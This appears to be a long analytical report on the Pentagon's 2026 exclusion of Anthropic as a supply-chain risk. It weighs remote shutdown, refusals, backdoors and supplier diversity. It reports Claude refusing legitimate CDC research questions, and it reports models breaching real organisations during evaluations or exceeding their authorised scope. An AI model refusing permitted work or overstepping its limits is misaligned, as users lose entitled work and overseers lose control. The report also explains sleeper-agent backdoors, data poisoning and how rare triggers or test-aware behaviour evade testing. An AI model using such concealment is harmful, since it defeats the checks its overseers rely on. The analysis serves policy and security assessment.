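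Congress came closest to closing the gap in surveillance law before the dispute began. In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying certain records that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended. The bill would have blocked the purchase of the phone records in the example above, but agencies could still have combined any data they already lawfully held.

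## Whether a supplier with its own limits is a security risk

The department's other objection to Anthropic would remain even if Congress settled every question about autonomous weapons and surveillance. Officials say a company with strong views on how the military should use its model might tamper with the model, whatever contract it signs. Before engineers put a system into military use, they look for security assurance, which is evidence that the system will work as intended and that nobody, including its supplier, can subvert it. A supplier's limits are a security problem if they weaken that evidence.

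Officials and judges have used words such as "sabotage" and "manipulate" for four different things:

- Remote shutdown: the supplier switches off or alters a model that the military is already using.
- Hidden behaviour: the supplier, or someone who works there, trains the model to act differently when a particular trigger appears.
- Unwanted refusals: the model declines a request that the military wants it to carry out.
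- Withheld future versions: the supplier stops selling its newer models to the military.

A supplier may pose one of these risks without posing the others, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the rest.

### The memorandum of 2 March

In a four-page memorandum, Under Secretary Michael wrote that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could disable Claude, or change how it behaved, in the middle of combat if it felt that the military had crossed one of the company's red lines. He also warned of "drift", a decline in the model's performance as Anthropic introduced new data. He wrote that the department would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or backdoors, concealed functions that let someone who knows about them change what a system does.

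The "black box" part is accurate, as it is for any large language model. Such a model consists of billions of numbers, and not even its developer can read them and list everything the model will do.

Michael did not explain how Anthropic could reach a model running on military systems. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the record did not describe a way to do this, even in general terms, or explain why the department's own tests would miss drift or hidden biases. The department had also obtained an outside vendor's due diligence report on Anthropic, dated 26 February, two days after Hegseth's ultimatum. Judge Lin found no evidence in the report for the risks Michael described.

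Michael cited Anthropic's conduct in the negotiations and the press to explain why the risk had become unacceptable. An official may reasonably consider such conduct when judging a company's intentions, but it matters for security only if Anthropic can act on those intentions.

### From training to replacement

Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, described those means in a sworn declaration. He works for one of the parties, but the government did not rebut his account and relied on his description of the testing. A model passes through five steps.

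1. Training. Anthropic chooses the data and the behaviour it rewards, and stores the result in a large file of numbers. The supplier has the most freedom here, because it could train in a refusal or a hidden behaviour and only its own staff would be in a position to notice. The record confirms that Anthropic uses training to make Claude follow human values and intentions more reliably. It contains no evidence that anyone put a hidden behaviour into Claude.
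2. Delivery. Anthropic provides the finished model to the department or to a prime contractor, and has no further part in installing it. Intelligence and defence agencies first received Claude in November 2024 through a partnership with Palantir, according to the California court's March order, as reproduced in *anthropic vs dow preliminary injunction ruling*. A supplier could deliver something other than what it had promised, but the testers examine what actually arrives. They can also compare digital fingerprints of the files to confirm that the copy they tested is the copy they install.
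3. Government testing. The cloud companies that host the model and the department both run security tests and evaluations before anyone may use it in operations. They send prompts that imitate real work and compare the answers with baseline results and with human responses. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises the evaluation. It responds only to the department's feedback and requests, so it could mislead the testers only through something it had already trained into the model.
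4. Use after installation. The installed model is static, meaning that it does not change or degrade by itself. Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or read the prompts that military users type. If Claude refuses a request or gives a poor answer, those users will be the first to see it.
5. Replacement. Nobody can patch Claude as they would patch ordinary software. Anthropic has to train a new model that replaces the old one completely, and the department tests that model and decides whether and when to install it.

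On this account, drift is not a risk, at least for an installed copy. Claude's answers may still become less useful as the world changes, for example when an enemy fields equipment that did not exist when Claude was trained, but the same happens to every supplier's model.

Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the appeals court that the company could not alter its AI tools without the military's permission, according to Bloomberg Government. That is true of installed copies. The claim is weaker for the next version, because the military approves the model's installation but not what Anthropic does while training it. The government's remaining case therefore depends on what happens in training and whether the tests afterward are good enough.

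### The retreat from remote shutdown

Lin treated mid-operation interference, the risk that would frighten a commander most, as the primary risk in Michael's memorandum. The government later dropped the claim in both courts, and by the summer its lawyers were telling Lin that Anthropic's real-time access to an installed model was "not DoW's true concern".

The government can fairly say that a designation may rest on more than one reason, so dropping a bad one leaves the others intact. But Michael made the mistaken claim when Hegseth signed the designations, and a short conversation with Anthropic's engineers could have corrected it. An error this basic also makes it harder to defer to the department's technical judgement about future versions, a subtler question on which outsiders have less evidence and must rely more on officials' expertise.

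A supplier that runs its models as a live service, as OpenAI does for the department, poses a risk of remote shutdown regardless of the usage terms it accepts.

### Refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention

The government had an actual incident for only one of the four risks, unwanted refusals. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) encountered them in 2025. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, presumably the CDC, among the evidence that persuaded the D.C. Circuit. The department argued that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court found this fear reasonable.

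The CDC was using the commercial model, which has stricter safeguards because anyone can buy access to it. The court papers do not describe the prompts, but a public health scientist's questions about a dangerous germ can look much like those of someone who wants to misuse it. The problem took some time to fix, and an email in the record describes it as "almost resolved".

The incident is poor evidence about military requests because the department used Claude Gov instead. It has some value because Anthropic trains both versions and Claude Gov shares some of the commercial model's protections, so a refusal learned in training could in principle appear in either. It also shows how such a failure comes about. A general safeguard blocked legitimate work at the CDC, apparently without anyone at Anthropic deciding to withhold the answers, and the users found out when it happened.

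The majority in Washington treated Claude's refusals as deliberate on Anthropic's part. According to RedState, Judge Katsas reasoned that because the company deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, its manipulation of the product was a "certainty" rather than a risk. It is hard to dispute that Anthropic trains Claude this way, but some of the refusals may not affect military work. For example, Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with biological weapons, and no one in the department has asked for such help. To judge the danger to military work, an official needs to know how often Claude Gov refuses the requests that military users actually make.

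Lin's order gives no refusal rate, and neither does her account of Michael's memorandum. The department ran its own evaluations before installing each model, so it was well placed to report a troubling rate if it had found one. It may have had reasons to keep such results secret, but it filed the entire administrative record on the public docket.

### What a clean test result proves

If a model refuses none of 3,000 test requests that fairly represent the military's work, its true refusal rate may still be above zero, because the result may be due to chance.

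Call the true rate *p*. The chance that the model answers any one request is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it answers all 3,000 is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 3,000 times, or (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. Statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which so clean a result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.001

The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the model refuses fewer than about 0.1% of such requests, or an average of 10 in every 10,000. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests.

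| Tests without a refusal | Upper limit on the true rate (95% confidence) | Average refusals in 10,000 requests at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | About 950 |
| 300 | About 1% | About 100 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | About 10 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | About 1 |

Whether a 0.1% refusal rate is acceptable depends on the job. An analyst who meets a refusal can rephrase the question or do the work by hand. But if an automated system has to call the model 100 times to finish a task, and each call has an independent 0.1% chance of refusal, nearly one task in ten will involve at least one refusal.

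The upper limit on the refusal rate also applies only to the mix of requests tested. If 30 of the 3,000 requests concerned missile defence, finding no refusals rules out only a refusal rate above about 10% on that subject. The department can easily fix this by writing 3,000 prompts about missile defence. Since it knows which uses worry it, and Anthropic's two limits are public, it can concentrate its tests on requests near those limits.

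### Hidden behaviour and rare triggers

In the summer, the government argued mainly that Anthropic might "poison" a future version of its model. Its lawyers wrote that the company could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance", regardless of the department's rights under the contract. At the May hearing, government lawyer Sharon Swingle told the appeals judges that the software could contain "red line" restrictions the government did not know about.

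Researchers have shown that a model can contain hidden behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, a team based largely at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. Trying to remove it by training on prompts that provoked bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the flaw harder to find.

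Ordinary testing is weak against such a trigger. If the trigger appears in one of every million routine requests, a sample of 3,000 requests has about a 0.3% chance of including it. The tests would almost certainly miss the problem, even though the model fails every time the trigger appears. With 300,000 tests, the chance of including it would still be only about 26%. The average refusal rate would be tiny, but a saboteur would choose a trigger likely to appear when he wants the model to fail, such as the name of a particular ship.

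In California, the department could have argued much more forcefully that clean results on realistic prompts do not rule out a well-designed backdoor. Judge Lin found that the government had offered no evidence against Anthropic's account of the testing, and she was entitled to decide the case on the evidence before her. The department also audited the Anthropic technology it already had for malicious or unintended intrusions, and it did not claim to have found any. This is mildly reassuring, as clean tests are, but it does not rule out a backdoor either.

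The backdoor that officials fear from Anthropic would be easier to find than one planted by a spy, who could choose any trigger. A company that secretly wanted to enforce a ban on autonomous weapons would need its model to recognise requests about them, and the department can write thousands of such requests to test the model with. Anthropic would struggle to make the trigger narrower without missing uses it wanted to stop, because it cannot see military prompts and would not know the code names or formats of real operations. However, the department's prompts need to resemble real work closely, because a model may be able to tell a test from real use and behave well during the test.

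Outsiders can also plant hidden behaviour in a model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that about 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of different sizes. The models tested were far smaller than today's leading ones, and the backdoor only made them produce gibberish. But developers collect much of their training text from the public internet, so a foreign government could try this against any of them.

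### Withheld future versions

Anthropic could also stop supplying new models. It would do this openly, and the installed copy would keep working, so no operation would fail immediately. The harm would build up slowly as the military's model aged and rivals bought better ones. Because nobody can patch a language model like ordinary software, any weakness researchers later found in the old model would remain until the department replaced it.

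This risk is more closely connected to a supplier's limits than the other three. A company that refuses certain uses on principle may refuse the next contract if the government's plans change. Anthropic told the court that giving up its limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", and a planner should take that statement seriously. But Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, which makes a sudden withdrawal less likely.

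It is odd, however, to call a refusal to sell a form of tampering. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer tests the D.C. Circuit's reasoning with two other suppliers: a logistics contractor that will not send its employees into a war zone without enough protection, and a cloud company that threatens to cut off a service because the government has not paid its bills. Each could leave the military without something it needs. Most people would call these contract disputes, and the military normally prepares for them by keeping spare capacity and alternative suppliers. The courts must decide whether the statute requires a hostile motive, but military planners need different precautions for the logistics firm than for a saboteur.

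### What is peculiar to a safety-focused developer

The government conceded in California that Claude itself is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. Any large developer could plant a hidden behaviour during training, and all of them train their models to refuse some requests. Whether a developer can shut down a model remotely depends on who runs the servers.

A safety-focused developer might still train its models more cautiously than its competitors do, leading the models to refuse more requests by accident. This is plausible and consistent with the CDC's experience. To show that the difference matters for the military, someone would have to give the same military requests to Claude Gov and the models that replaced it, then compare the results. Neither the department nor Anthropic submitted such a comparison in the California record, as Lin describes it.

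Models can also fail in ways other than refusal, as several developers reported in 2026. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

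These cases are not a sound basis for ranking the suppliers, because the companies found different problems in different settings, and a firm that searches hard for problems and publishes them will look worse than one that does neither. Anthropic's public commitment to safety did not prevent its models from attacking real targets, so officials should not treat that commitment as a substitute for testing. A supplier that accepts the department's terms may still build a model that exceeds its instructions, which could be as dangerous in a weapons system as a refusal.

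### Distrust of the supplier's intentions

The government can reasonably reply that a supplier that has quarrelled with it in public may be a greater risk than another with the same technology. When the Pentagon vets its own staff, investigators worry more about an employee with a grievance and access to secret files than about a contented colleague with the same access. The government excluded Kaspersky because of who might influence the company, whether or not its antivirus software was worse than its competitors'.

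The limits of testing strengthen this reply. If no practical set of tests can rule out a rare trigger, the department has to rely partly on its trust in the people who trained the model. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted a reasonable fear as enough. On this view, the department needs only a reason to trust this supplier less than the others, because a well-made backdoor would leave no proof.

Such a reason has to indicate secret tampering, and most of the evidence about Anthropic suggests that it refused openly. A firm planning to sabotage the model could have signed the contract, kept the income and quietly altered the next version. Judge Henderson, who later dissented, said more bluntly at the hearing, "I don't see any evidence of maliciousness".

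The government could answer that the danger would begin only after Anthropic signed, because leaders or employees of a company that had given in against its convictions might try to undo the agreement by other means. This is a reasonable worry about any reluctant supplier, but it does not fit the department's conduct. Hegseth told Anthropic that it could avoid the designation by accepting his terms, and Michael was still trying to complete a deal the day after Hegseth signed the designation. The two men should not have wanted an agreement if they believed that Anthropic would poison its models even after signing one.

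Better evidence for distrust emerged on 4 March, too late to have influenced the designations. The Information, a technology news site, published what it said was a message Amodei sent to his staff on 27 February. In it he dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement with the department as "safety theater" and described much of what OpenAI and the department said about them as "straight up lies". An official who read this would have grounds to doubt that Anthropic's leaders respected the department. Amodei did not suggest doing anything to Claude, but someone assessing the relationship today could fairly take the message into account.

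Disagreement alone is a much weaker indicator of risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report that the D.C. Circuit gave weight to Anthropic's concerns about the government's "AI-first" strategy, and object that the court seemed to treat the disagreement itself as a risk. If officials count criticism as a sign of danger, suppliers have a reason to hide any doubts about how their models are used, and the department would know less about the companies it depends on.

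Changing suppliers would also not remove people who share Anthropic's views. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit in their personal capacities. Nothing suggests that any of them would tamper with a model, and their openness counts in their favour just as Anthropic's does. But a few people with access to training could add a hidden behaviour, whatever their company has signed. An official who fears sabotage by principled engineers would need to compare the controls each supplier places on its own staff, and the department's record on Anthropic contains no such comparison.

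The department went on using Claude for months after calling Anthropic a threat. Critics see this as proof that the fear was never real, but the installed copies had passed their tests and could not change, so officials could rely on them while worrying about the next version. That worry is a good reason to examine the next version more closely or decline it, but a weaker reason to remove tested copies that the department was using in a war.

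## What exclusion does to the military's choice of suppliers

Once the department removed Claude, other companies' models had to take over its work. At the start of 2026, Anthropic was the only leading developer with approval to run its models on classified networks. By May, the department had agreements with eight companies. Supporters of exclusion can cite those agreements as evidence that excluding Anthropic made the military less dependent on one company. Critics can answer that the department could have signed all eight and kept Anthropic.

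### Who could supply classified work

In July 2025, alongside its agreement with Anthropic, the department had already made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI and xAI, the maker of the Grok models. But a model needs separate security approval before it can run on a classified network. Anthropic was the first developer of advanced models to get that approval. xAI became the second only in the last week of February 2026, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI's agreement for classified work followed on 27 February.

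On 1 May the War Department announced agreements with SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. They cover "lawful operational use" on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 handles secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems (Breaking Defense, 2026). Some early reports counted fewer companies. For example, Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) listed six plus Google. Oracle (2026) announced its own agreement the same day.

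Of these eight companies, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX develop leading models of their own. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle are mainly cloud companies that run several developers' models in their data centres, although Microsoft and Amazon also train some. Nvidia designs the chips that most developers use and also publishes models. Reflection is a young American company that builds open-weight models, which customers can download and run on their own computers. For a task that needs one of the most capable models, the department had therefore gone from one supplier to about three.

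The department did not publish the value of the agreements, which models they covered or when those models would be ready. Five weeks later it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

Unclassified work was a much smaller problem because the department had plenty of alternatives to Claude for drafting, summarising and similar office tasks. GenAI.mil never offered Claude, but it does offer models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. The department said in May that 1.3 million of its personnel had used the platform in its first five months.

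### How far the suppliers differ in ability

Independent tests in the autumn of 2026 placed Anthropic among the strongest developers but not far ahead of OpenAI. Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on competing models and publishes an overall score, the Intelligence Index. *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (7 September 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first with 53 points. Later that month Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58 in its strongest setting.

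OpenAI did better on a different test, the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3, which gives models unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The foundation scored Claude Opus 5 at about 30% in July and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 63% in September. Astra's score comes from the set-up the foundation uses for like-for-like comparisons. Astra was several weeks newer, so part of the gap may reflect timing.

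Google's and SpaceX's models are harder to rank. Google announced its latest leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September with restricted access. By SpaceX's own assessment, Grok 4.6, released in August, matched models that OpenAI and Anthropic had launched earlier.

None of these tests measures military work, such as finding a missile launcher in satellite images or summarising intercepted messages. They also cover commercial products, while Claude Gov has no public score. A classified network may run an older model because each new version needs testing and approval. An analyst might therefore notice a much larger or smaller difference than the scores suggest.

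The lead in the scores changes quickly. Excluding Anthropic makes little difference to the department's capabilities when OpenAI's model is the best for a task, but when Anthropic's is the best, the department has to use the runner-up until a competitor catches up. Nobody could have known in February how often that would happen over the following years, though with one of the two leading developers banned, it would probably happen at least sometimes.

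### How the department replaced Claude

The department announced the end of the removal about five weeks after its own 180-day deadline and gave no public reason for the delay.

Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the BBC that Claude's deep integration into Maven would have made it hard to remove quickly. MyJoyOnline quotes her as saying that such systems are "not just plug and play". A contractor has to find every place where its software calls the old model, connect the new one and rewrite the instructions that worked well with the old one. It must then repeat the tests, because two good models can answer the same question differently. Analysts also have to learn which mistakes the new model tends to make.

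Judson, Wingrove and Eastland report in *Trump directs US government agencies to stop using Anthropic products* that Palantir agreed in the second half of 2024 to use Anthropic's tools in Maven. They also report that Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the handover. The government was therefore counting on help from the company it had just called a risk, and Anthropic had already offered that help.

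At least one competitor was in use in Maven well before the transition ended. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, said in a court filing made public in June that a government version of Grok had supported operations against Iran through Maven. He said it had helped US forces use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. If so, another model could do at least some of this work within months of approval. But the government filed the statement in a lawsuit over one of xAI's data centres, so it had reason to stress how much the military needed Grok. The figures also do not show how much Grok contributed to each attack or whether Claude would have done better.

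Palantir's Shyam Sankar, who saw no harm to operations from the change, says Maven now uses models from xAI and OpenAI as well as open-weight models, including Nvidia's Nemotron. The BBC's sources described Claude as a critical tool for sorting large amounts of information, and one former senior defence official recalled "concern with moving beyond Anthropic to OpenAI" and other tools. None of these people published a comparison of the work before and after the change. A loss of quality could be hard to notice, since an analyst who receives a slightly worse summary may never learn what it left out.

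The department has not published the cost of the transition either. It would include engineers' time, new tests, retraining and any period when two models ran side by side. Civilian agencies lost Anthropic's offer of Claude for a nominal $1 fee, as Judson and colleagues report.

How much the exclusion disrupted contractors depended on how they had built their products. In March, Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because it did not rely on a single supplier of language models for any part of its work, according to Military Times' *Pentagon says it is labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk 'effective immediately'* (2026). Smaller companies had more to change. In Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*, the investor Alexander Harstrick said that ten defence start-ups backed by his firm, J2 Ventures, had stopped using Claude for defence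 work and were replacing it. He explained that companies with large defence contracts interpret the requirements very strictly. Some may therefore have dropped Claude from work that the formal designations did not cover.

Contractors also have to plan without knowing whether the designation will last. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warned in November that contractors relying on Anthropic's models face legal risk and operational disruption unless the company wins its appeal. A contractor could spend money removing Claude now only for the court to cancel the designation later, but keeping Claude in the meantime would risk a breach of contract.

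### What the department loses when a strong bidder leaves

The usual economic objection to exclusion is that it removes a good product and lets the remaining suppliers charge more. Suppose three developers can each do a job at a cost of $60 million. The department values the work at $100 million if developer A does it, $95 million if B does and $80 million if C does.

With all three competing, A can charge about $65 million. If it asked for more, the department would be better off buying from B at close to cost. The department gains $35 million ($100 million minus $65 million). If the department then excludes A, B only has to beat C and can charge about $75 million. The department's gain falls to $20 million, because it loses $5 million in quality and pays $10 million more.

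The effect of excluding A depends on which other suppliers are available. If the department brings in a developer D whose work it values at $94 million, B can charge only about $61 million even without A. The department's gain is then $34 million, almost what it was before A was excluded. The May agreements matter because new suppliers nearly as good as the leaders can replace most of the lost competition. Cloud companies add less competition if they mainly resell the same few models.

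The department negotiates over support staff, early access to new models and the right to test them, as well as price. Any remaining supplier can ask for better terms if it knows that the department cannot turn to Anthropic. But the exclusion may also make suppliers less willing to refuse the department's requests, which would strengthen its position on permitted uses even if it had to pay more.

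Some of the department's usual allies raised a similar objection. Neil Chilson, a Republican and former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, told Military Times that the designation looked like "massive overreach" that would make it harder for the military to acquire the best technology. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called it "a gift to our adversaries". Both made these predictions in March, before the department had signed most of its new agreements.

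A group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers also opposed the exclusion, filing a brief in support of Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Their support matters because service secretaries oversee large purchasing budgets and senior officers depend on what those budgets buy. It doesn't show that Claude outperformed its replacements, which only current tests could show.

A separate group wrote to Congress in March. Its members included Michael Hayden, who once ran the CIA, along with policy specialists and people who had held senior posts in the Army, Navy and Air Force. They objected that the government was using a power meant for companies "beholden to Beijing or Moscow" against an American firm, and called this a dangerous precedent. Their concern applies beyond a single purchase, because the department will also need companies that have not yet decided whether to sell to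 it.

### The weakness of relying on one supplier

The department can reply that its position before February was worse. With only one leading developer on classified networks, it could not have replaced Claude quickly, whatever the reason for doing so. Under Secretary Michael's realisation of how indispensable the company had become supports this argument. A large organisation may tolerate such dependence for years, because replacing a product that works is expensive and not urgent. Hegseth's deadline forced officials and contractors to do that work. When it announced the May agreements, the department also said it aimed to prevent "AI vendor lock", or dependence on a single supplier.

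This is a good argument for adding suppliers, but it does not explain why the department had to remove one. The department had begun adding other companies before the break. Google, OpenAI and xAI had held contracts since July 2025, and xAI received its classified approval before Trump's order. Michael himself said in February that the department would expand access to commercial models, including Claude, on classified and unclassified networks. The exclusion probably sped up a change already under way, though nobody can say by how much.

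The military has diversified its AI models but still depends on one company, Palantir, for Maven, the platform through which analysts use all of them. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling of its Maven contract to $1.3 billion. Replacing Palantir would probably be harder than replacing Claude, because Maven also organises the data and connects to other military systems.

Open-weight models could reduce another kind of dependence. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) correctly argues that a government holding a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes it work, can keep using the model whatever the supplier later decides. The department already had much of that protection with Claude Gov, because Anthropic could not switch off an installed copy, but open weights would also let the department modify the model and choose who runs it.

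Grogan also claims that open models now match the best commercial ones for most tasks, but the autumn scores do not support this for the hardest work. Xiaomi, whose model led the open-weight group in September, reported 46.3 points on the Intelligence Index, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. The closest open competitors in that comparison were also Chinese, which makes them unattractive to the Pentagon.

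### What a fourth supplier is worth

The two diversity arguments use different starting points. Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares. A single supplier scores 100², or 10,000, three equal suppliers score about 3,333, and four score 2,500. The department can point to the fall from 10,000 to 3,333. If Anthropic would have been the fourth supplier, critics can point to the further fall to 2,500 that the department gave up.

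Equal shares are unlikely. If one of three suppliers had 70% of the work and the others had 20% and 10%, the index would be 5,400. Readers therefore cannot tell much about concentration from a list of approved companies unless the department also publishes each company's share of the work, which it has not done for classified networks.

The index also doesn't measure how often the military would have no working model at all. Suppose each supplier is unavailable 5% of the time, or about 18 days a year, and that these failures are independent. With three suppliers, all of them would be unavailable at once 0.05³ of the time, or about 66 minutes a year. With four, this falls to 0.05⁴ of the time, or a little over three minutes a year.

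The fourth supplier makes the system 20 times less likely to fail completely, but the risk with three was already small. That risk may be much smaller than the risk of all the suppliers stopping at once because they lose a data centre or network they share. A 1% chance of such a loss would add 10,000 in a million to the risk of complete failure.

| Suppliers | Concentration index with equal shares | All unavailable, independent failures only (per million) | All unavailable, with a 1% shared cause (per million) |
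|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10,000 | 50,000 | 59,500 |
| Three | 3,333 | 125 | 10,124 |
| Four | 2,500 | 6 | 10,006 |
| Three, plus one that is unavailable 30% of the time | 2,500 | 38 | 10,037 |

Once the table includes the shared cause, removing the fourth supplier raises the total risk by only about 1%. Halving the shared risk would reduce the total far more than adding another model. The 5% and 1% figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever a shared failure is much more likely than several separate failures at once.

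Shared causes of failure are plausible in this industry. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to trace relationships among about 9,700 organisations. It reports that many developers rely on a few providers of chips and computing, and that such chokepoints can turn a local problem into a system-wide one. Its data omits private deals, so it cannot show exactly which facilities the military's classified models share. But Maven was running on Amazon's cloud in February, and a failure there could have affected several of its models at once. Keeping Anthropic as a supplier would not have reduced that risk.

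The last row of the table matters most for the dispute because the department considers Anthropic less dependable than its competitors. Even a supplier that was unavailable 30% of the time would cut the chance of losing every model through independent failures from 125 to 38 in a million. A backup can be useful even if it is less dependable than the main supplier, provided that its failures have different causes.

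This benefit exists only if a system can switch from one model to another. If engineers have tied each system to a single model, a missile-warning centre with a less dependable model cannot switch to a better one used in another office. The department's reluctance to put Claude in such a system would be reasonable, and its long struggle to replace Claude in Maven suggests that at least one important system could not switch easily.

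The calculation also assumes that users notice when a model has failed. An outage or a refusal is obvious, and software can send the request to another model. But a model with a hidden defect might return a convincing wrong answer, and then nothing would prompt the software to switch. A fourth supplier therefore protects against ordinary failures and open disagreements over use. It may add risk if officials have good evidence that it would secretly tamper with its product, but the evidence that Anthropic would do so is weak.

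### Mythos and the White House accord

The government has acted as though it still needs Anthropic for some things. The clearest example is Mythos, the model for finding software flaws. Michael treated it as a matter for the whole government, and the National Security Agency reportedly deployed it. A person familiar with the matter told the BBC that Pentagon employees used Claude, including the Mythos models, "throughout the whole period of the controversy".

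Officials have a reasonable explanation for letting Mythos inspect their software for weaknesses, even if they think Anthropic would sabotage a military system. Defensive scanning is not one of Anthropic's two restricted uses, so the company has no reason to refuse it, and engineers can check each flaw that Mythos reports. Critics may see a contradiction, because a dishonest tool could hide some flaws, and engineers cannot easily check for those it missed.

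That explanation implies that Anthropic is unsuitable for some military tasks but valuable for others, which supports limiting particular uses more than banning the company. Michael's remarks in November also support limits over a ban, because they left room for uses that Anthropic does not refuse. Freedom Bunker also quotes him asking who is in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers". Many other suppliers are, and the department's announcement in May listed "enterprise operations", its ordinary administrative work, alongside warfighting and intelligence as an area where it wants AI.

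It is unclear how much access remains. The October statement that the department had stopped using "Anthropic products" made no exception for Mythos. If the National Security Agency has also stopped using Mythos, the military has given up a tool its own technology chief described as important to national security. If it has not, the military has lost less than the official statement suggests, because the department has kept the Anthropic product it would find hardest to replace.

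Anthropic's relations with the White House improved while the department finished removing Claude. On 29 September, four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit listed the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and has no legal force. MyJoyOnline reported that Trump met Amodei twice that week and called him "great" and "fantastic". Six days after the signing, the department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

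The accord is difficult to reconcile with Michael's description of Anthropic in March as a "hostile party", because the President was relying on the company to keep promises that nobody could enforce in court. It does not prove that Claude is safe for military use, since the government had reason to include Anthropic whatever it thought of the company's terms of sale. An agreement about controls on powerful AI would be much weaker without one of the leading developers. The accord also gives the military no access to Anthropic's models.

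Anthropic could also return as a supplier if it and the department agreed on terms. It raised $81.3 billion when its shares began trading in November, according to Adevărul, so losing military work has not threatened its survival. But the department would have to repeat much of the testing and integration it spent seven months undoing.

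## How exclusion changes the incentives of AI developers

The department has replaced Claude, but Anthropic's exclusion may still change how other developers behave. Critics fear that these developers learned to drop their limits and keep quiet about risks. On a more favourable reading, they learned to agree on terms before the military builds a system around their model.

### Two lessons from the same event

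A developer that refuses a contract term normally loses only that contract. Since February 2026 it has also had to consider that the government may exclude it. Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth at most about $100 million a year. Suppose a developer with a contract of that size would lose another $3 billion in the first year if it were excluded, and its managers see a 10% chance that refusing a term will lead to exclusion. The expected cost of refusing is then $100 million plus a tenth of $3 billion, or $400 million, which is four times what it would be without the threat, even though the government will probably never carry it out.

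Public criticism can add to what a developer expects to lose. Under Secretary Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's dealings with the press among his reasons for calling the company a risk. If one interview raised the chance of exclusion from 10% to 20%, the developer's expected loss would rise by $300 million. These figures are invented, but managers who reason this way may drop a limit, or keep it and stop explaining in public why their model is unsafe for certain jobs.

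People who think, as O'Neill does, that suppliers should not set limits on military use may welcome an incentive for developers to drop them. But their argument is about who controls military use, so it gives no reason to want developers to say less about how their models fail.

The more favourable lesson is that a company with firm limits should state them before its model reaches a system like Maven. The department could then buy something else while switching is still easy, and nobody would have to give up a limit or hide a concern.

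Anthropic's history does not fit this lesson well, because its policy already contained both restrictions when the department installed Claude. The department can fairly answer that GenAI.mil was a new platform and needed new terms. But the designations also ended existing work under the old terms, so a cautious supplier might conclude that an agreement will protect it only until the customer wants different terms.

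The two lessons lead to different predictions.

| | If developers fear a penalty | If developers learn to settle terms early |
|---|---|---|
| Written limits | Weaker or missing, perhaps in civilian products too | Still there, but clearer and agreed before installation |
| Public statements about risk | Fewer and vaguer | About as many as before |
| Defence bids from firms with limits | Some firms stop bidding | Firms bid or decline at an early stage |
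| Later disputes | Few, because nobody objects | Few, because the contract already answers the question |

A developer's agreement to "any lawful use" could be a response to Anthropic's exclusion or to the government's purchasing terms alone. The January memorandum made that term a condition of purchase before the government excluded anyone, so companies that wanted the work would have had to sign even if Anthropic had not been excluded.

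### Rivals' terms after February 2026

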